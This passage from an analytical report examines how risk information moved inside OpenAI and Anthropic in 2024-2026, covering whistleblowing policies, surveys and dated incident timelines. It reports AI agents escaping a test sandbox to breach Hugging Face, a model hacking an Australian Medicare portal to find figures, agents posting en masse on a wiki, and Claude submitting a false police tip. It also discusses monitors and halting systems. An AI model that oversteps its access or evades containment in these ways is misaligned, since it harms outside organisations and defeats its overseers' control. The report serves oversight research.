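Several newer studies examine how employees feel about using AI at work, which is different from openness about its risks. For *Safety First* (2026), Reich, Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 2,257 employees of one international consulting firm. They measured psychological safety with 11 statements based on Edmondson's work and asked employees whether they used AI tools.

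People who felt psychologically safer were somewhat more likely to use AI. Each extra point of psychological safety went with 30 per cent higher odds of using it, equivalent to an average employee's chance rising from about 56 to 62 per cent. Among those who already used AI, psychological safety wasn't clearly linked to how often or for how long they had used it. People were surveyed only once, so the results can't show that psychological safety led anyone to try AI.

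The paper also describes the scale inconsistently, as seven-point in the methods and five-point in the results. The average score of 3.91 would be good on a five-point scale but slightly below the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

None of this shows whether employees would report a danger. Someone who uses AI all day but never mentions that it invents figures in clients' reports would count as a success in the study. A colleague who refuses to use it and tells everyone why would not, despite being more open about risk. One of the 11 statements is about whether team members raise concerns about plans and decisions. It would be more useful to compare the answers to that statement with what people did after an AI tool made a serious mistake.

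Interviewers for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) came closer to studying openness. They asked developers at one company about their concerns with AI, including concerns about the product, and how it felt to be responsible for code they hadn't written. Their follow-up questions were mostly about the reasons for these feelings. They would also have needed to ask whether the developers had told anyone who could act on their concerns, and what happened after that.

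### What we know from inside frontier AI companies

No published survey appears to show what share of staff at frontier AI companies know their reporting channels, trust them or have used them. The Future of Life Institute asks the companies 16 questions about whistleblowing policies but doesn't ask their staff.

The closest available evidence comes from conversations that the campaign group AIWI held with current and former insiders. In its post *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*, AIWI reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal system for raising concerns. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

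The post doesn't give the number of people interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may trust their employers less than most. The interviews also took place before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI expanded its own, so awareness may have improved. Still, the two quoted remarks suggest that a survey should ask whether employees fear dull assignments or poor reviews, since a promise not to dismiss them does little to address those fears.

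Transformer gives further reasons why staff at OpenAI might hesitate to raise concerns. Most could lose their jobs at short notice, along with valuable future payouts. The company's reporting channels also ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute. We still don't know how many employees hesitate for these reasons.

AIWI worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey on raising concerns for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The university's ethics board approved the questions, which cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how companies assess concerns and which channels exist. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. The core survey takes five minutes and an optional extension takes ten. AIWI was still recruiting respondents in mid-2026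 and plans to publish a report.

Anonymity makes it hard to check that respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer and to look for contradictory responses. It also says it will monitor data on how people complete the survey, although the same page promises "no metadata collection". AIWI may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably want an explanation before taking part.

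Self-selection will be harder to deal with. Suppose 20 per cent of a company's staff distrust its reporting channel, and a campaign group and the company each survey the staff. Distrustful staff may be keen to answer the campaigners but reluctant to answer their employer.

| | Distrustful staff who answer | Other staff who answer | Distrust in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group's survey | 20% | 5% | 50% |
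| Company's own survey | 30% | 60% | 11% |

Neither result is close to the true figure of 20 per cent, even though everybody answered honestly. If the two surveys used the same questions, the true figure would probably lie between their results. Companies that signed the EU code may already run such surveys, but they don't have to publish the results.

Employees who have never needed a reporting channel can only guess how well it works, so it would help to ask them about events as well as trust. The questions could cover whether they had noticed a serious risk in the past year, whom they told, and whether they got an answer with a reason.

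AIWI (2026) counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which company insiders raised concerns about AI safety anonymously through journalists. We can't infer from this count how often internal channels fail, because it leaves out every concern that a company resolved quietly. We would also need to know whether the insider in each case had first told someone at the company, and how that person responded.

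## What happened to risk information inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Enough evidence is now public about several episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic to trace information about a risk from the people who first saw it to the people who could act on it, or at least to the point where it can no longer be traced. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and the rest from journalists, outside researchers and emails that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

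### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI replied that it had never taken back anyone's shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former employees from the agreements. Such a clause applies to people who leave, but current staff can also learn from it something about how their employer treats critics.

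Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, resigned the same week. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for a long time. Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike had access to the executives, and by his account they heard his concerns and chose differently. Executives can reasonably reject a concern after hearing it, and Leike's posts were too short for outsiders to judge who was right.

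In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. Anthropic and OpenAI have since adopted parts of the first two requests in the policies described earlier, while the last request is still the most disputed.

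### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI published with it contain enough dates to follow the warnings:

1. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet. OpenAI had meant to prevent both.
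2. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. Responders found the next day that agents had taken control of it. They closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July.
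4. On 8 July agents found another way out. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.
5. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the main warning signs 46 days before the breach. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Two groups inside the company had the information, but it did not reach the people who decided to resume testing.

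This is the clearest published example from an AI company of a warning that failed to reach senior staff. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone was afraid to speak up. The staff on call seem to have judged the activity harmless, much as Ruth's lead did. OpenAI doesn't say in its summary whether the team that noticed the problem in May told anyone, so the team may not have reported it, or its report may have been lost later.

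It is less certain that a better-informed leader would have prevented the breach. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. But the responders on 5 July already knew that agents had taken over an internal service, and OpenAI still restarted the tests two days later. Leaders who also knew about the message board might still have restarted them.

OpenAI estimates that its current automated monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so it had the benefit of hindsight. By comparison, a report that reached the right person in May would have given the company more than six weeks to act. Staff reports may be too slow to stop an agent during an attack, but they could have been fast enough here.

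Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its records for other organisations its models had affected. It found that on 18 June an unreleased model had broken into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and broke into the portal to look for them. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's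 medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from the tabled emails. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff opened the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email arrived.

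The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach later that month and called it "obviously unacceptable", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of the breach. It knew about the breach for at least the last 29 of those days and may not have known before then. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

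The wait did not produce an accurate report. In its September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. In a statement 18 days later, which *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces at length, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Waiting can be reasonable, since an early report can be wrong and cause needless alarm, but an early warning marked as provisional would have served the agency better.

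OpenAI apologised in that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). It remains unclear when OpenAI's executives first heard about the breach. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune.

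### An episode that outsiders made public

OpenAI also knew about an episode it did not announce. In mid-May its agents began posting on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for years. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and published their findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

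Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that the company confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". According to Reuters, OpenAI kept quiet while it was under pressure over Hugging Face. Both explanations could be true, but OpenAI's would be more convincing if outsiders had known how many similar episodes there were. A few days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the problem went well beyond one wiki.

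In this case, information seems to have spread among staff without the company telling the public. If the employees' accounts are right, a survey could have found that people at OpenAI talked freely about the wiki while no one outside knew about it.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic learned about its own incidents because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after that disclosure, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July.

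Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the tests. Neither company knew this until July, so no employee was withholding a warning. The two companies needed to check an ordinary assumption with each other, which was whether the machines were online.

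The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI's public account reached a competitor, which acted on it within days, whereas the airline whose crew narrowly missed a mountain in 1974 had no way to warn other airlines.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while preparing files for METR in August, staff found some records that the first review had missed. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The prospect of outside scrutiny helped the company find the January incident before METR had received the files.

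Anthropic wrote in July that it was taking a blameless approach and would handle the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also listed several ways in which its incidents compared favourably with OpenAI's. One was that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real, though Anthropic cautioned against drawing conclusions from such isolated cases.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. It notified the government agencies involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

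According to Fortune, one of the cases was a false tip that Claude submitted in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Although the tip went to spam, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm may well have been minimal, but Anthropic could not know that without asking the police what they had done with the tip. Even an apparently trivial incident can be worth reporting quickly if only the recipient can tell whether it matters.

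### How long each step took

The table sets out the dates for each episode. "Unknown" means that the public accounts described here do not settle the date.

| Episode | When it happened | Someone inside noticed | It reached people who could stop it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Early signs in May, breach 11–13 July | Early signs about 26 May, breach 19 July | In part, 27 June and 5 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
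| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September | Late September, by the government |
| OpenAI: German wiki | From mid-May | Unknown, but weeks before September | Unknown | Unknown | Early September, by Reuters and outside researchers |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | 23 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | By 9 September | 9 September |
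| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Unknown | Unknown | About two months later | October |

The largest gap is in the escalation column, which matters most for judging a transparency culture. Companies tend to publish the dates when a model misbehaved and when they told outsiders, but seldom the date when an executive first heard about the problem. Adding that date to each incident report would take little effort and would show whether warnings were reaching executives faster each year.

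Detection often took longer than disclosure. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to discover its April incident, but three days to notify the organisations once it had found all three. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Both cases occurred at OpenAI in the same summer, so its general culture alone can't explain the difference. The Hugging Face intrusion was already public, while nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

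The episodes also went wrong at different steps. Encouraging staff to speak up might have helped with the warnings in May and June, if the people who saw those warnings had kept raising them. It would not have helped with Anthropic's misconfigured tests until somebody looked at the records.

### Tens of thousands of episodes, out of how many?

These published cases are a small part of what the companies are examining. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 26 September) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took actions that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her unnamed sources said the total could grow much larger.

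It is hard to tell from this number how often models misbehave. The number combines successful attempts with failed ones, and real use with tests in which researchers tried to provoke bad behaviour. The sources also gave no total number of runs, saying only that companies conduct hundreds of thousands or more. If there were 30,000 episodes, they would make up 10 per cent of 300,000 runs, but only about 0.006 per cent of 481 million, the number of records in Anthropic's wider scan. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, which could make the share smaller still.

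The number of episodes also depends on how an episode is defined. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, which could be recorded as one episode or as hundreds. In Anthropic's wider scan, a first automated check flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and a second check of those records found only the four incidents the company already knew about. A reporter could truthfully have cited either figure.

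The number suggests that companies' records contained a great deal that nobody had yet examined properly. Reviewing 30,000 episodes at 15 minutes each would take 7,500 hours, or nearly four people working full time for a year. These companies can afford that, but it would be harder to spot the few episodes that an executive needs to hear about that week.

Counting published incidents doesn't show how many occurred in total, and can make more open companies look less safe. The collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only mean that Anthropic had published more detail. The collection also notes that public accounts often give very little information, which makes incidents hard to grade.

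### Researchers who spoke out

While the companies searched their records, some of their staff criticised them in public. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of risking people's lives by racing to build ever more powerful models. Several colleagues still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

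Anthropic's public position partly matched his. A few days earlier, it had repeated its view that the whole industry needed to pace the development of frontier AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). They seem to have disagreed partly about what a company should do while its competitors carry on.

The endorsements are some evidence that Anthropic's staff could criticise the company without expecting to lose their jobs. But they came only from people who chose to speak, and we can't count those who agreed with Coxon and kept quiet. Curi also points out that top AI researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They risk relatively little by speaking, because any competitor would hire them, whereas a contractor who reads model outputs for an hourly wage has much less security.

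Staff at OpenAI were just as outspoken, and their criticism appears to have had some effect. Curi reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work more closely with state lawmakers on regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson described internal debate as "a good thing", but said that the company's policy positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. The influence of staff is hard to separate from that of the technology, since the researchers see the same technology.

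In early October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in The Atlantic that he had left. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that the harm from its errors was growing. He also called his former colleagues clever, hard-working people who try to make good choices. His criticism was more about how the company manages risk than about anyone hiding it. OpenAI had made a similar point when it called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", although it concluded that it could continue with stronger safeguards.

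On 24 November Axios reported that staff at AI companies had fears about models their employers had not released. Warnings about unreleased models are especially hard for outsiders to assess because hardly anyone outside the company can test them. Staff may therefore be the only people who can warn about these models, and they may be unable to support their claims without revealing confidential information.

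### Three dismissals and the case for secrecy

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three researchers. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). At least two had worked on safety and alignment. The Wall Street Journal reported that the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026).

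OpenAI did not name the three, but the Journal did. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had written on X on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI dismissed him three weeks later. The company accused the three of mishandling information, so his dismissal doesn't show that it punished him for his opinions.

A researcher who says publicly that AI is dangerous may influence the wider debate, but gives executives and outside experts little to investigate. A test log is more useful for preventing harm because it gives them something specific to examine, but it is also much more likely to be confidential. A company can therefore tolerate a good deal of public criticism while tightly restricting access to the evidence behind it.

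There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A cybersecurity test log sent to an outside evaluator might contain a working method of attack, a customer's data or a weakness that another organisation has not yet repaired. Secrecy towards outsiders can also support internal openness, because executives who expect leaks may restrict logs to a handful of people, leaving fewer employees able to notice a danger.

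But if the log only shows that a model cheated, and the evaluator already works for the company under a confidentiality agreement, sharing it would do little damage and could reveal something that staff had missed. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for an outside evaluator. Companies also have a commercial interest in deciding what counts as sensitive, since they can apply that label to an embarrassing result as well as a dangerous technique.

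OpenAI's statement is consistent with either kind of log. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared, whether they had raised the matter internally first, and whether the company treats leaks about its products the same way as leaks about safety. None of this is public. OpenAI may be unable to explain more without revealing the information it wants to protect or being unfair to its former employees.

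Even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage others, because colleagues can see that three people who worked with outside evaluators lost their jobs but can't see the evidence against them. A just culture depends on staff knowing which behaviour is unacceptable. OpenAI could publish examples of what employees may share with evaluators and tell them whom to ask when they are unsure. It could also let an independent person examine the case and confirm in general terms that the company applied its rules consistently.

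### What prompted each change

The incidents led both companies to stop some of their work and change their rules.

| Response | When | What seems to have prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and reviewed past ones | 23 July | OpenAI's public disclosure, then Anthropic's own first findings |
| OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks | Announced 18 August | The Hugging Face breach, and the abilities of a coming model |
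| OpenAI promised clearer rules on escalating concerns and stopping tests | 26 August | Its own investigation of the breach |
| OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misbehaviour | 5 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Announced 9 October | Its own review of unintended actions |
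| OpenAI introduced new rules on halting and reviewing models | November | The incidents and pauses of the previous months |

The accounts described here contain no report of an employee's warning starting any of these changes. Outside discovery or publicity clearly prompted the promise of a disclosure framework, and another company's openness prompted Anthropic's first review. The other changes came mostly from monitoring and investigations inside the companies, while journalists and governments were watching closely. We can't tell whether the companies would have paused training without that attention.

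Internal warnings may still have prevented harm without becoming public, because when one works there may be no breach, investigation or announcement. In a possible example mentioned by The Straits Times, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 after finding that it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Somebody at the company must have reported those results, and somebody with authority must have acted on them. However, a model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, so the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that was dangerous but sold well.

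The pauses are stronger evidence that leaders will make sacrifices. OpenAI said in August that its response had caused significant expense and research delays, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. Outsiders can't verify most of this, though a false claim would be risky because so many of the company's employees talk to journalists.

One of the August rules addresses the decision by on-call staff on 27 June to let a test continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This makes uncertainty a reason to stop, whereas engineers before Challenger's last flight had to prove that a launch was unsafe. However, the rule applies only to automatic alerts, so an engineer whose concern has not triggered one may still have to persuade others to pause.

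OpenAI went further in its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It must also present evidence that a model is safe enough, in what it calls a safety case. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this safeguard depends on someone giving the order. Before the Hugging Face breach, 46 days passed between the first sighting and the attack without anyone giving an order that kept the agents contained.
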